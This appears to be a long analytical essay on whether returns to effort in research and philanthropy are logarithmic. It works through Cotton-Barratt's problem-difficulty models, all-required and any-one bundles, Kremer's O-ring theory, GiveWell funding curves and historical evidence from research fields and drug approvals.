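The marginal return is one over the difficulty of the next problem. It starts at 1/x and barely changes while total effort C is much smaller than cx, so returns are linear at first. The marginal return has halved when C reaches cx. Well beyond that point it is close to c/C, which is the logarithmic pattern, and each doubling of C solves about 0.69c more problems.

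Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems in a spreadsheet. The first has difficulty 1 and each is 1.05 times harder than the one before, so the last has difficulty 125. He put the total difficulty at 2,484, but this leaves out the last problem, and the full sum is 2,610. In this field c is about 20. The nearly linear stretch therefore lasts about 20 units of effort, which is less than 1% of the total but enough to solve 14 problems.

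| Total effort | Solved, easiest-first | Solved, equal parallel effort | Cost of next problem, easiest-first | Cost of next problem, equal parallel effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 | 49.6 | 33.9 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 | 98.1 | 47.1 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 | none left | none left |

Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of 2 when people solve the easiest problems first, as it would on a logarithmic curve. It falls by a factor of only 1.4 when they divide their effort equally and work on the problems in parallel. People who work in parallel have solved fewer problems at every stage before the end, and they need 1,000 units to solve the 58 problems that someone going easiest-first could solve with about 320. But they have put a lot of effort into problems they haven't solved yet, so the later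 ones take less additional effort to finish.

After 58 solutions, for instance, each of the 42 remaining problems has had 16.1 units of effort. The easiest has difficulty 16.9, so all 42 must receive 0.8 more units each, or 34 in total, before the next solution. As problems are solved, the same effort is divided among fewer of them. Once about 20 are left, this outweighs their growing difficulty, and from around 1,900 units onwards each new solution takes less effort than the last. The final problem, with a difficulty of 125, needs only 6 more units after the one before it is solved.

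With difficulties spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, the marginal return under equal parallel effort is 1/(z ln(y/z)), where z is the effort already spent on each unsolved problem. This is also the chance that a team working on a single problem will solve it with the next unit of effort, after spending z without success. The earlier result for N subproblems was exactly logarithmic because each subproblem had a fixed budget and unspent money was not reallocated. Moving that money to unsolved problems makes the later part of the curve more linear and eventually bends it upwards.

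Cotton-Barratt noticed this distortion but doubted that it matters much. When he doubled the field to 200 problems, each still 1.05 times harder than the last, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the factor of 2 expected from logarithmic returns. The distortion also requires a list of problems that gets shorter as work proceeds. He thought this might fit a project such as the classification of finite simple groups, in which mathematicians set out to find every member of a family of algebraic objects, but that in most fields more work leads to more questions.

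He also conjectured that people who know how much each problem is worth, but not how hard it is, should work on all of them in parallel, with effort in proportion to the benefits. The box model supports this. If a problem worth b has received effort z, the expected value of another unit of effort, judged in advance, is b/(wz), which is the same for every problem when z is proportional to b. The rule works only if there is enough effort to take every problem past x, because a problem that gets less than that has no chance of being solved. With less effort available, it is better to drop some problems and concentrate on the rest.

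### What makes the returns more linear

Cotton-Barratt's assumptions lead to a logarithmic curve, and relaxing them mostly makes the curve straighter. For example, returns diminish less if the problems are similar in difficulty. When problems have equal benefits and are solved from easiest to hardest, the last offers x/y times the return of the first, where x is the difficulty of the easiest problem and y is that of the hardest. This ratio is 1/125 in the 100-problem field, but it would be 1/2 if the hardest problem were only twice as difficult as the easiest.

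Kwa's pile of rubbish is an extreme case because every load costs about the same to remove. One reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* objected that this example has diminishing returns too, because only so many trucks and people fit into a back yard. This limits how fast the owner can usefully spend money. But a single truck that comes back every day can clear the pile at a constant cost per load, so returns to total effort remain linear unless the owner is in a hurry.

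A steady supply of new easy problems has the same effect, even when difficulties vary widely. Suppose each solved problem opens up two new ones on average, with difficulties drawn from the same log-uniform range. People who work on the easiest problems first will solve the easy new ones before returning to the harder ones. Once half of the new problems are easier than the hardest problem reached so far, each solution adds on average one new problem that is easy enough to solve next. In the 100-problem field this happens at a difficulty of about 11, and from then on each solution takes about 4 units of effort indefinitely. If each solution opens up less than one new problem on average, the supply eventually runs out, and returns diminish again at high levels of effort.

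New problems can also become easy because of earlier work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "cumulative deepening" for a series of achievements that get harder to reach from the original starting point, while the products of earlier stages reduce the work each later stage needs. A simple example is finding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. Someone starting from scratch has to read all n digits, but someone who has kept the answer for the first n − 1 has to read only one more. The work from scratch grows with every stage, but the extra work for each stage stays the same, so returns are linear.

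EdgeBench measured a benefit of this sort on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 on average when it worked continuously for 12 hours, keeping its files and record of feedback. It scored 36.1 when it spent the same 12 hours on six fresh attempts and only the best result counted. This supports the idea that earlier work reduces the effort needed for later work, though in this case not by enough to make the returns linear.

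Returns also diminish more slowly if hard problems outnumber easy ones, or if they are worth more. Suppose the number of problems at each level of difficulty, counted per doubling, grows in proportion to D^h, and the worth of a problem grows in proportion to D^v. Under easiest-first work, the cost of everything up to difficulty D grows roughly as D^(1+h), and the benefit per unit of effort at that point is proportional to D^(v−1). Once the easiest problems are out of the way, the marginal return is therefore proportional to 1/C^η, with

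η = (1 − v)/(1 + h)

Returns are logarithmic if η is 1 and linear if it is 0. Cotton-Barratt's assumptions amount to h = 0 and v = 0, which give η = 1. If each doubling of difficulty contains twice as many problems as the one before, h is 1 and η falls to a half, so total benefit grows with the square root of effort. No finite value of h makes the returns exactly linear.

When worth is proportional to difficulty (v = 1), a problem that is ten times harder is also worth ten times as much, so finishing problems one at a time gives constant returns to effort. Working on all problems in parallel with equal effort gives accelerating returns, because the most valuable problems take effort from the beginning but are solved last. If worth rises faster than difficulty, the hardest problems yield the most worth per unit of effort, so starting with the easiest is a mistake.

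A bundle can also have returns that diminish faster than logarithmically. Suppose someone has many lines of inquiry to pursue before making a decision. Each takes a day, their values add up, and each is half as valuable as the one before. The total value can never exceed twice that of the first day, and ten days are enough to get 99.9% of that limit. A logarithmic curve needs costs that vary over many orders of magnitude and benefits that don't. In this example every line takes the same time but the benefits shrink quickly, so further work soon becomes almost worthless.

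### Power laws and GiveWell's returns

ABlank reached a closely related result from another direction, in *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. The post sets difficulty aside and sorts all the ways of spending a dollar by their cost-effectiveness, q. Suppose the amount of money that people can spend near each value of q is proportional to 1/q^m, a power law with m above 1. There are then few excellent opportunities and a great many poor ones. A funder who starts with the best and works downwards can spend an amount proportional to 1/q^(m−1) before cost-effectiveness drops to q. Turning this around, the marginal return after spending C is proportional to 1/C^η, where

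η = 1/(m − 1)

Economists call such a curve isoelastic, because a given percentage increase in spending reduces the marginal return by the same percentage at every level of spending. Returns are logarithmic when m = 2. When m is larger, mediocre opportunities are more plentiful relative to excellent ones, and returns diminish more slowly.

Cotton-Barratt first replied that the two models assume different distributions, since his was roughly log-uniform. ABlank pointed out that Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems is the m = 2 case, and Cotton-Barratt agreed. When all the problems are worth the same, a problem of difficulty D has cost-effectiveness q = 1/D. The problems in a small interval of difficulty cost c dD, which equals c dq/q².

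A commenter noticed that with η at 1 or above, the first dollar in ABlank's model produces infinite benefit. This happens because a pure power law contains opportunities of unlimited quality. The easiest-first curve avoids this because no problem is easier than x, so its marginal return starts at 1/x and the curve begins with a short linear stretch.

In 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote that it was modelling GiveWell's giving opportunities as isoelastic, with an exponent of η = 0.375. Doubling funding would then lower the marginal return by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. Total benefit would grow as C^0.625, so the same doubling would raise it by 54%. Open Philanthropy expected returns closer to logarithmic in research and advocacy, which depend more on people. The 0.375 came from fitting a curve to GiveWell's projections of its own opportunities, not from measuring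 past results.

In ABlank's model, an exponent of 0.375 requires m to be about 3.7. If all problems are worth the same, this means each doubling of difficulty contains about 3.2 times as many problems as the previous one. But the exponent is the same if a problem's worth grows with the square root of its difficulty and each doubling contains 1.26 times as many problems. The exponent therefore measures how flat the curve is but doesn't identify the cause.

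*Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023) gives two reasons for the flatness. GiveWell's marginal recommendations are often for commodities such as drugs and bednets, which charities can supply on a large scale at a similar cost. Other donors also already pay for many of the best opportunities, so Open Philanthropy's money falls on a flatter part of the curve.

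The second reason can have a large effect even if the curve for the whole cause stays the same. GiveWell's median projection for other donors' giving in 2024 was $421 million, while Open Philanthropy was committing $100 million a year. Doubling the $100 million would raise the total by 19%, and with η = 0.375 the marginal return would fall by about 6%, compared with 23% if the total doubled. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still described GiveWell's curve as flatter than its own, partly because directly delivering health programmes is easier to scale up than advocacy or research.

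Splitting a cause into parts can also make its returns more linear if the parts start with different amounts of funding. Suppose returns are logarithmic within every district of a country, so that another dollar is worth one over the district's present funding. Suppose also that funding rises evenly from almost nothing in the worst-served district to plenty in the best-served. A charity starts with the worst-served districts and raises them all to a common level. To double that level, it must reach twice as many districts and spend twice as much in each on average, which takes four times the budget. Doubling the level halves the marginal return, so η is 1/2 for the country although it is 1 in every district.

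In his reply to ABlank, Cotton-Barratt still found the log-uniform model natural for the difficulty of making important breakthroughs, but he thought a power law might better suit opportunities to fund research. His reason was that there could be a great deal of mediocre research to pay for, especially once a funder advertises that it has money. He added that if earlier donors have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones should all be about equally good, which would flatten the start of the curve for later donors.

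### How common are realised logarithmic returns?

In *Part 4* of his series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) presented a "law of logarithmic returns" for research, lobbying and industrial innovation. He was more cautious later, in the comment on Kwa's post that used the COVID vaccine example. He wrote that some problems that people solve through many small contributions do have realised logarithmic returns, but that these are a "significantly smaller class" than the problems whose returns are logarithmic only in expectation.

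The expected curve for a single problem is logarithmic whenever nobody has much idea of D. The realised curve for a bundle is logarithmic only if the actual difficulties spread evenly over a wide range, worth is unrelated to difficulty, people do the problems in at least roughly easiest-first order, and easy problems don't keep appearing. Ignorance about the difficulties can't replace any of these conditions. A funder who knows nothing about a pile of 100 equally heavy sacks may forecast logarithmic returns, but the number of sacks moved will still rise linearly with effort.

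The bundle must also contain many subproblems. If their difficulties are independent and log-uniform over a thousandfold range, each has about a 10% chance of falling within any given doubling. With 10 problems, there is a 35% chance that a particular doubling contains none of them, and the realised returns will be visibly uneven. With 100 problems, a doubling typically contains 10, give or take 3. It takes about 900 problems to reduce the typical variation to 10% of the expected number. A research field might contain that many separate questions, but a typical cause on a donor's list, divided into a dozen subproblems, does not.

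Returns are exactly logarithmic only if η = 1, which requires any tendency for harder problems to be more numerous to be cancelled by a tendency for them to be worth less. Most bundles will have some other exponent. The difference is small over a single doubling of effort, where the marginal return falls by a factor of 2 if η is 1 and by 1.7 if η is 0.75. Over a thousandfold increase, it falls by a factor of 1,000 if η is 1 and by 178 if η is 0.75. The logarithmic curve is therefore a fair approximation for many additive bundles when a funder is deciding whether to double the budget of an established field, but it may be wrong by a factor of five or more when the funder is comparing a new field with one a thousand times larger.

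## Theory: when every part is needed, or any one will do

Two kinds of bundle are not additive. An all-required bundle yields nothing until people have solved every part, as with a spacecraft whose systems must all work. An any-one bundle is a set of approaches to the same goal, and a single success is enough. If the parts are independent, the logarithmic curve is usually a bad choice for either kind, even though both resemble the original all-or-nothing problem more closely than an additive bundle does.

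### A hundred parts, all required

Suppose a project has 100 parts whose difficulties are independent and log-uniform between 1 and 1,000. The team finishes each part before starting the next, so the project's difficulty is the sum of the parts' difficulties. A single part has a mean difficulty of (y − x)/w = 999/6.91, or about 145, and a standard deviation of about 227. The mean of the sum is 100 times as large, about 14,500, but the standard deviation is only √100 = 10 times as large, about 2,300.

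Nobody can reliably predict the difficulty of any one part even to within a factor of ten. The total, however, will fall within 16% of its mean about two times in three, because easy parts offset hard ones. The chance of success follows an S-curve that is close to a step, rising from about 2% at a total effort of 10,000 to about 97% at 19,000. That increase in effort is less than one doubling, and a logarithmic curve covering a thousandfold range would rise by only 9 percentage points over it.

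A funder can therefore be right that every part is a mystery but wrong to expect logarithmic returns from the whole. Splitting the problem into parts leaves the realised curve as a single step and makes the expected curve nearly as abrupt.

The calculation assumes that the team can move effort freely from finished parts to unfinished ones. If each part has its own fixed budget, every budget must be large enough for its part, however hard that part turns out to be. An even chance of finishing all 100 then requires about 953 units for each, or 95,300 in total, compared with about 14,400 when effort can move.

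The order of work doesn't change the total needed to finish the project, but it matters if the project might have to be abandoned. Suppose two parts require 10 units of resources each, and one of them has a 50% chance of proving impossible. A team that starts with the doubtful part uses 15 units on average, while a team that leaves it until last always uses 20.

### When one part dominates

With only a few parts, there is less averaging. The table uses the same range of difficulties, from 1 to 1,000.

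| Number of parts | Mean total difficulty | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | Chance that the hardest part is at least ten times as hard as the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 157% | not applicable |
| 2 | 289 | 111% | 44% |
| 5 | 723 | 70% | 13% |
| 10 | 1,446 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 14,462 | 16% | practically zero |

Cotton-Barratt's worry that one sub-question might carry nearly all the difficulty is therefore realistic for two or three parts of this kind, but not for a hundred. With two parts, the chance of finishing both is 8% at a total effort of 10, 41% at 100 and 97% at 1,000. The effort needed still varies over several orders of magnitude, as it does for a single problem. But each tenfold increase in effort raises the chance of success by more than the one before, because finishing with little effort requires both parts to be easy.

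One part can also dominate a large bundle if it might be far harder than all the others combined. Suppose the 100-part project needs one more part, whose difficulty could be anything up to 10 million. The original 100 parts then behave like a single routine task with a difficulty of about 14,500, and most of the uncertainty comes from the new part.

This is Cotton-Barratt's case of an unknown task with a routine part that takes 1,000 units. If the unknown task is log-uniform between 1 and 100,000, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units adds 60 percentage points to the chance of success, because it covers every case in which the unknown task takes less than 1,000. The next two doublings add 10 and 7 points, and later ones add close to 6. Cotton-Barratt expected returns to remain roughly logarithmic in this upper range. If the routine part takes R units, the marginal return is 1/(w(z − R)) once z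 is past R + x, so the neglectedness of such a problem depends on how much people have put in beyond R.

### The COVID vaccine

The predictable part can be so large that early spending achieves almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a COVID vaccine in the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Nobody had spent anything on the problem when COVID emerged, but the first $2 million could not have paid to distribute a vaccine to billions of people.

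Distribution is also graded, since each vaccinated person benefits even if others are still waiting, but it can't begin until a vaccine exists. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a vaccine costs between $10 million and $10 billion, log-uniformly, and that delivering it to everyone costs another $150 billion at a constant price per person. Spending produces no benefit until the vaccine is found, and each dollar spent after that produces the same benefit. The chance that the vaccine exists is zero when total spending is $2 million, a third at $100 million, two-thirds at $1 billion and certain at $10 billion. The expected return on another dollar therefore rises up to $10 billion and then stays constant up to $150 billion, so the graph of expected benefit against spending is mostly a straight line.

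Cotton-Barratt added that early work can be valuable because it attracts later funding, and that this might make expected returns roughly logarithmic again. He didn't think this applied to COVID, because far more than $2 million in funding was obviously coming whatever the early work achieved.

### Shared difficulty

The hundred-part project has a steep curve because its parts are independent. If an unknown common factor makes all the parts harder or easier together, their differences in difficulty no longer cancel, and the curve becomes logarithmic again.

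Suppose each part's difficulty is the product of a shared factor, log-uniform between 1 and 10, and an individual factor, log-uniform between 1 and 100. Each part can still have any difficulty from 1 to 1,000. The 100 parts together take about 2,150 units of effort, give or take 250, when the shared factor is 1, and about 21,500 when it is 10. The total is spread almost log-uniformly between these figures, so each doubling of effort within that range adds about 30 percentage points to the chance of success.

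The individual factors average out and only blur the ends of the curve, so the w in the formula for the marginal return is now the width of the shared factor alone, ln 10 = 2.3. If the shared factor had a thousandfold range, the return would again be 10% per doubling.

The result is more general than this example. Let g(u) be the expected value from effort u when the shared factor is 1, and suppose that a shared factor of F makes everything take F times as much effort. If F is log-uniform between x and y, the marginal return is [g(z/x) − g(z/y)]/(wz), the same formula as for a single problem with graded benefit. If the range is wide enough, the marginal return is close to 1/(wz) when z is near the middle of it, even if g is a steep S-curve.

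Shared difficulty makes the result of an additive bundle harder to predict but leaves the expected curve unchanged. In an all-required bundle, it changes the expected curve from something close to a step into a logarithm. A funder therefore needs to know how much of the difficulty is shared. If the first ten parts each take five times as long as planned, and this would lead the team to expect the same of the other ninety, much of the difficulty is shared.

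### Parts that multiply

Economists have a standard model of production in which every task matters. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, which malfunctioned at the temperature of its launch and caused it to explode. A product requires n tasks, and the worker on task i has a skill qᵢ between 0 and 1. Expected output is

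E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, α determines how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The qs multiply because mistakes by different workers are independent and any of them can spoil the product.

A worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker has a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or that the worker always leaves the product with 95% of its value. The model therefore covers both all-or-nothing and graded parts, and expected output is the same for both.

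Because the values of q are multiplied, output falls by 75% if the workers on two tasks become half as skilled. The benefit of improving any other task also falls by 75%, because the improvement applies to a product worth a quarter as much. With 100 tasks, a q of 0.95 on each gives less than 1% of the full value, 0.99 gives 37%, and 0.999 gives 90%. Raising everyone's skill together therefore has increasing returns. Kremer noted that other versions of the model have decreasing returns, and that which version is right is an empirical question whose answer varies by industry.

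Kremer also warned that it is difficult to say how many tasks a job contains. Waiting on tables could count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (handling the order, the food and the payment) with a q of about 0.99 each. Both descriptions give the same output. Counting a hundred parts in a problem is therefore little help in predicting its returns unless the parts can fail separately.

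Later work has combined this kind of production with the opposite kind. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second type of job, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models an economy in which inputs to production are complementary, so problems at any point in the chain can greatly reduce output. In the same model, final goods substitute easily for one another, so national income depends disproportionately on the most productive sectors.

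### Between additive and all-required

Many fields lie between the two extremes. Suppose each practical application of a field needs solutions to m of the field's subproblems, picked at random. When researchers have solved a share s of the subproblems, the share of applications that are ready is about s^m. This is the additive bundle when m is 1, and it comes close to the all-required bundle when m is very large.

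If people solve the easiest subproblems first, and the difficulties are spread log-uniformly, the share solved after total effort C is ln(1 + C/(cx))/w, as before, where c is the number of subproblems per unit of the logarithmic scale. Raising this to the power m and differentiating twice shows that returns increase until

1 + C/(cx) = e^(m−1)

and diminish after that. For m = 5 the right-hand side is about 55. If the hardest subproblem is 1,000 times harder than the easiest, researchers reach this point after only 5% of the total effort, when they have solved 58% of the subproblems and obtained 7% of the value. If m is above 1 + w, which is 7.9 in this example, returns increase until the last subproblem is solved.

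| Share of total effort spent | Value, m = 1 | Value, m = 2 | Value, m = 5 | Value, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| 10% | 67% | 45% | 13% | 2% |
| 25% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The values in the column for m = 5 rise in close to a straight line. Each new result takes more effort than the last, but it also makes more of the earlier results useful, and these effects roughly cancel over most of the range. Moderate dependence among subproblems can therefore make total returns more linear, even though each application is still all-or-nothing. But with a much smaller m the curve flattens early, and with a much larger m most of the value arrives near the end.

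### When one success is enough

Kremer mentions a case that reverses the O-ring logic, in which a second worker backs up the first on a critical task such as flying an airplane. If each pilot has a 90% chance of managing alone, the chance that at least one can is 99%. The better the first pilot is, the less a good second pilot adds, so it is best to pair the strongest pilots with the weakest.

In research, one success is often enough, because several approaches might lead to the same solution. Suppose there are 10 approaches with independent difficulties, each log-uniform between 1 and 1,000, and a team has 20 units of effort. If it spends all 20 on one approach, its chance of success is ln 20/ln 1,000, or about 43%. If it spends 2 units on each of the 10, each approach has about a 10% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

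The team has a slightly better chance of success, 68%, if it divides the effort among six or seven approaches. But if it divides the effort among 20, with 1 unit for each, it has no chance, because an approach needs more than 1 unit to succeed.

Returns in an any-one bundle diminish much faster than logarithmically. If the team divides its effort equally among the 10 approaches, raising the total from 10 to 20 units adds 65 percentage points. The next doubling adds 24, the one after that 8, and the fourth 2. At least one of the ten independent approaches is probably easy, and once the team finds it, the rest are unnecessary.

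Shared difficulty also weakens the case for spreading effort. In the extreme case where all 10 approaches have the same unknown difficulty, putting 2 units into each gives a 10% chance of success in total, because the approaches succeed or fail together. Putting all 20 units into one approach still gives 43%. A team choosing between these two plans should spread its effort only if it is at least 60% confident that the approaches are independent.

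Cotton-Barratt's other awkward case is an any-one bundle with two approaches, an uncertain quick method and a slow but certain one that takes 100,000 units of effort. He placed the spike in probability at around 100,000, but effort spent on the quick method may contribute nothing to the slow one. The team then has to decide when to give up on the quick method. Suppose the quick method's difficulty is log-uniform between 1 and 10 million. Another unit of effort on it is worthwhile as long as that unit's chance of success, multiplied by the 100,000 units success would save, is more than 1. The team should therefore switch after about 15,000 units, when the quick method has had a 60% chance of succeeding. The remaining 40% of the probability arrives all at once when the slow method finishes, at a total of about 115,000 units.

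### Going back to abandoned approaches

When an approach fails, a team may not know whether it chose a bad approach or the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models this situation. A solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach, which is either valid or flawed. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver cannot see which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is.

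The best plan when the difficulty is unknown includes returning to earlier approaches, whereas a solver who knew the difficulty would do best to give each approach the same amount of effort and then drop it for good. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if it is easy. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and the second until 2.12, then divides effort between both until 2.25 before trying a third.

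Bayes' rule explains the return to the first approach. When the second approach fails too, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 60% to 69%. This makes the first approach's failure weaker evidence against it, so the probability that it is valid rises from 41% to 43%. Its prospects are slightly worse overall, because even a valid approach is now expected to take longer, but starting a new approach has also become less attractive.

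The solver waits longer before adding each new approach, because it must first put more effort into all the existing ones. It keeps adding approaches indefinitely if a hard problem is merely slow to solve, but if a hard problem is impossible, it stops at some maximum number and only continues with the old ones. Wu notes that returning to earlier approaches can also be the best plan when the difficulty is known, provided that some approaches look more promising than others from the start. A laboratory that revives an old idea may therefore already know how hard its problem is.

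Wu also considers an entrepreneur who pays for new ideas but must share the reward with an investor. The entrepreneur tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. An any-one bundle may therefore have worse returns in practice than those calculated for an ideal team.

Wu's model does not produce a logarithmic curve because it has only two levels of difficulty, but a simpler version with many levels does. Suppose equally promising approaches never run out, and a success takes D units of effort on average. The chance of success by total effort z is about 1 − e^(−z/D), which is nearly linear at first and flattens later. If D itself is log-uniform between x and y, the formula for shared difficulty gives a marginal return of (e^(−z/y) − e^(−z/x))/(wz), or about 1/(wz) in the middle of the range.

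### Concentration, coordination and neglectedness

The shape of the curve determines how a funder should divide money. Suppose a funder has 20,000 units of effort to divide between two causes, each a hundred-part project with independent parts. Dividing it equally gives each project a 2% chance of success, or 0.04 expected solutions in total. Giving all of it to one project gives that project a 99% chance, or 0.99 expected solutions, about 25 times as many.

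Ten funders with 2,000 units each can get the same result, but only if they all choose the same project, since any of them acting alone would achieve nothing. When returns diminish, each funder can do fairly well by looking for the best use of its next dollar. With a steep threshold, funders have to coordinate, for instance by making pledges that take effect only if the total reaches a target.

The average return on a hundred-part project is highest at about 18,000 units, so a funder starting from zero should give at least that much or nothing. If a small change of opinion persuades them that the project is a slightly better use of money than the alternatives, they should go straight from nothing to about 18,000 units.

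This advice depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. Suppose instead that the two causes are independent and have the partly shared difficulties described earlier, so that each has a total difficulty spread between about 2,150 and 21,500. Putting 20,000 units into one cause gives 0.97 expected solutions, while dividing them equally gives each cause a 67% chance of being solved, or 1.33 expected solutions in total. Splitting the money is now better, even though each cause has as many parts as before and still requires all of them.

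The size of the budget matters too. Moorhouse imagines someone choosing between two personal projects with the same expected cost, which is just within budget. One project's cost is predictable and the other's is very uncertain. The predictable project is the better choice, but if the budget were well below the expected cost, the uncertain one would be better, because only its cost might fall within budget.

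Increasing returns also weaken the case for choosing neglected problems. *Against neglectedness* calls problems "clustered value problems" when progress on them brings comparatively little or no benefit for much of the way. Consider two identical projects, each with a hundred parts, where the first has received 1,000 units and the second 14,000. If marginal returns were proportional to 1/z, another unit would be worth 14 times as much in the first project as in the second. In fact, it is worth practically nothing in the first, but raises the second's chance of success by about 0.018 percentage points, which is close to the most that a unit ever adds.

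Feng gives solar energy as an example of an area that is far from neglected but may still be on the steep part of an S-curve. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Solar therefore has room to grow, but these figures don't establish that another dollar achieves more than the last one did.

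Almost any new field has a more modest threshold. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) explains that a newcomer to a cause almost nobody works on has to build up the knowledge from scratch and probably start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner. When looking into baitfish, fish stocking and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes, saulius had at first counted this neglect as an advantage. A commenter suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a particular size instead of for one extra dollar, since a large investment may cover the set-up work when a small one would not.

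A commenter on Kwa's post met this problem while studying adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors. The commenter could not find any organisations working on it for donors to fund. Donors could pay to create some, but the commenter doubted that the returns would be logarithmic. Set-up costs are easier to estimate than the difficulty of a whole problem, so a funder can treat them as a routine part, like the R in the earlier formula, and enter the field only with enough money to cover them.

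## Records of research fields

A research field consists of many questions, most of which are either open or settled. In theory, if the benefits of settling them add together, returns to the field should be smoother than returns to a single problem, and under some conditions logarithmic. Historical records of what fields spent and produced can be used to test this.

Most fields have grown for decades at a fairly steady percentage rate, which suggests a simple test. If total effort is z = z₀e^(gt), where g is the yearly growth rate, and total results are k ln z, then

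yearly output = d(k ln z)/dt = kg

A field with logarithmic returns should produce about the same amount each year while its budget grows at a steady rate g. If the marginal return is instead proportional to 1/z^η, where z is cumulative spending, yearly output grows at a rate of (1 − η)g. With g at 5%, fifty years of linear returns (η = 0) would raise yearly output about twelvefold, η = 1/2 would raise it 3.5-fold, and logarithmic returns (η = 1) would leave it unchanged. A field that owes nearly all its value to one or two discoveries would produce very little for long periods, and then its output would jump.

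In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cited four kinds of evidence: drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the historical progress of research. Experience curves are rather indirect evidence. They show that the cost of making a product typically falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number made doubles. Progress is therefore logarithmic if it is measured by percentage reductions in cost, but the saving in dollars shrinks with each doubling, and much of the learning happens in factories. Quality of life improves for many reasons besides research. Of the four, drug approvals come closest to a count of solved problems.

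### Rescher's law and the quality of results

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for science in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he claimed that knowledge is the logarithm of the available information, so knowledge grows linearly when information grows exponentially.

Part of this follows from Rescher's decision to measure knowledge by the depth of the classification needed to organise it. If every heading divides into ten subheadings, a million facts fill six levels and ten million fill seven. Depth therefore rises with the logarithm of the number of facts, however useful the new facts are.

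His claim about quality is easier to test. Rescher (2006), in *Quality Retardation*, argued that higher-quality results are rarer and also increase more slowly. In one version of the idea, important results grow with the square root of total output and first-rate results with its logarithm. If a field's output grows from 10,000 papers to a million, the number of important papers then rises tenfold, while the number of first-rate ones rises by only 50%. If each researcher publishes at a steady rate, the field has linear returns in papers but logarithmic returns in first-rate results.

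Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's principle against publication data for 19th-century mathematics and physics. The data mostly supported Rescher, including his claim that growth is slower at higher levels of quality, and the two disciplines behaved alike. In their early phases, however, a square-root law fitted better. This roughly matches the easiest-first curve, which starts nearly straight and only later becomes logarithmic.

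The number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly relative to the logarithm of manpower. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, the returns were constant or increasing, so even within one discipline the pattern of returns depended on what counted as a result.

### Percentages or transistors

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known modern evidence. It found that in one field after another, research effort grew rapidly while progress stayed roughly steady. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the whole US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and productivity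 growth per unit of effort had fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the increase in researchers, since productivity growth itself fell by a factor of about 1.8.

How strongly this record supports logarithmic returns depends on the unit. Bloom and his co-authors define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so effort doubled roughly every ten years, and chips became about thirty times denser with each doubling. Returns were logarithmic when measured in percentage improvements, but they increased steeply when measured in transistors per chip, because each doubling of effort added far more transistors than all the earlier work put together. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge that their question is whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

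The choice of unit matters less where progress is slow. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses their figures for soybeans, which show that yields grew by about 1% a year while research effort grew by a factor of between 6 and 24. Over 45 years, compound growth of 1% stays within about 3% of a straight line, so soybean research had close to logarithmic returns whether progress is measured in percentages or bushels.

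The right unit of progress for a funder is one that tracks the benefit. Percentages are appropriate if every doubling of chip density is worth about the same to users, but they are badly misleading if a thousand times more computing makes possible things that people value a thousand times as much.

### New drugs

Drug approvals suit the test because a regulator either approves a drug or does not. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, or by half about every nine years. Yet approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010. Flat output with spending growing by roughly 8% a year is very close to what logarithmic returns predict.

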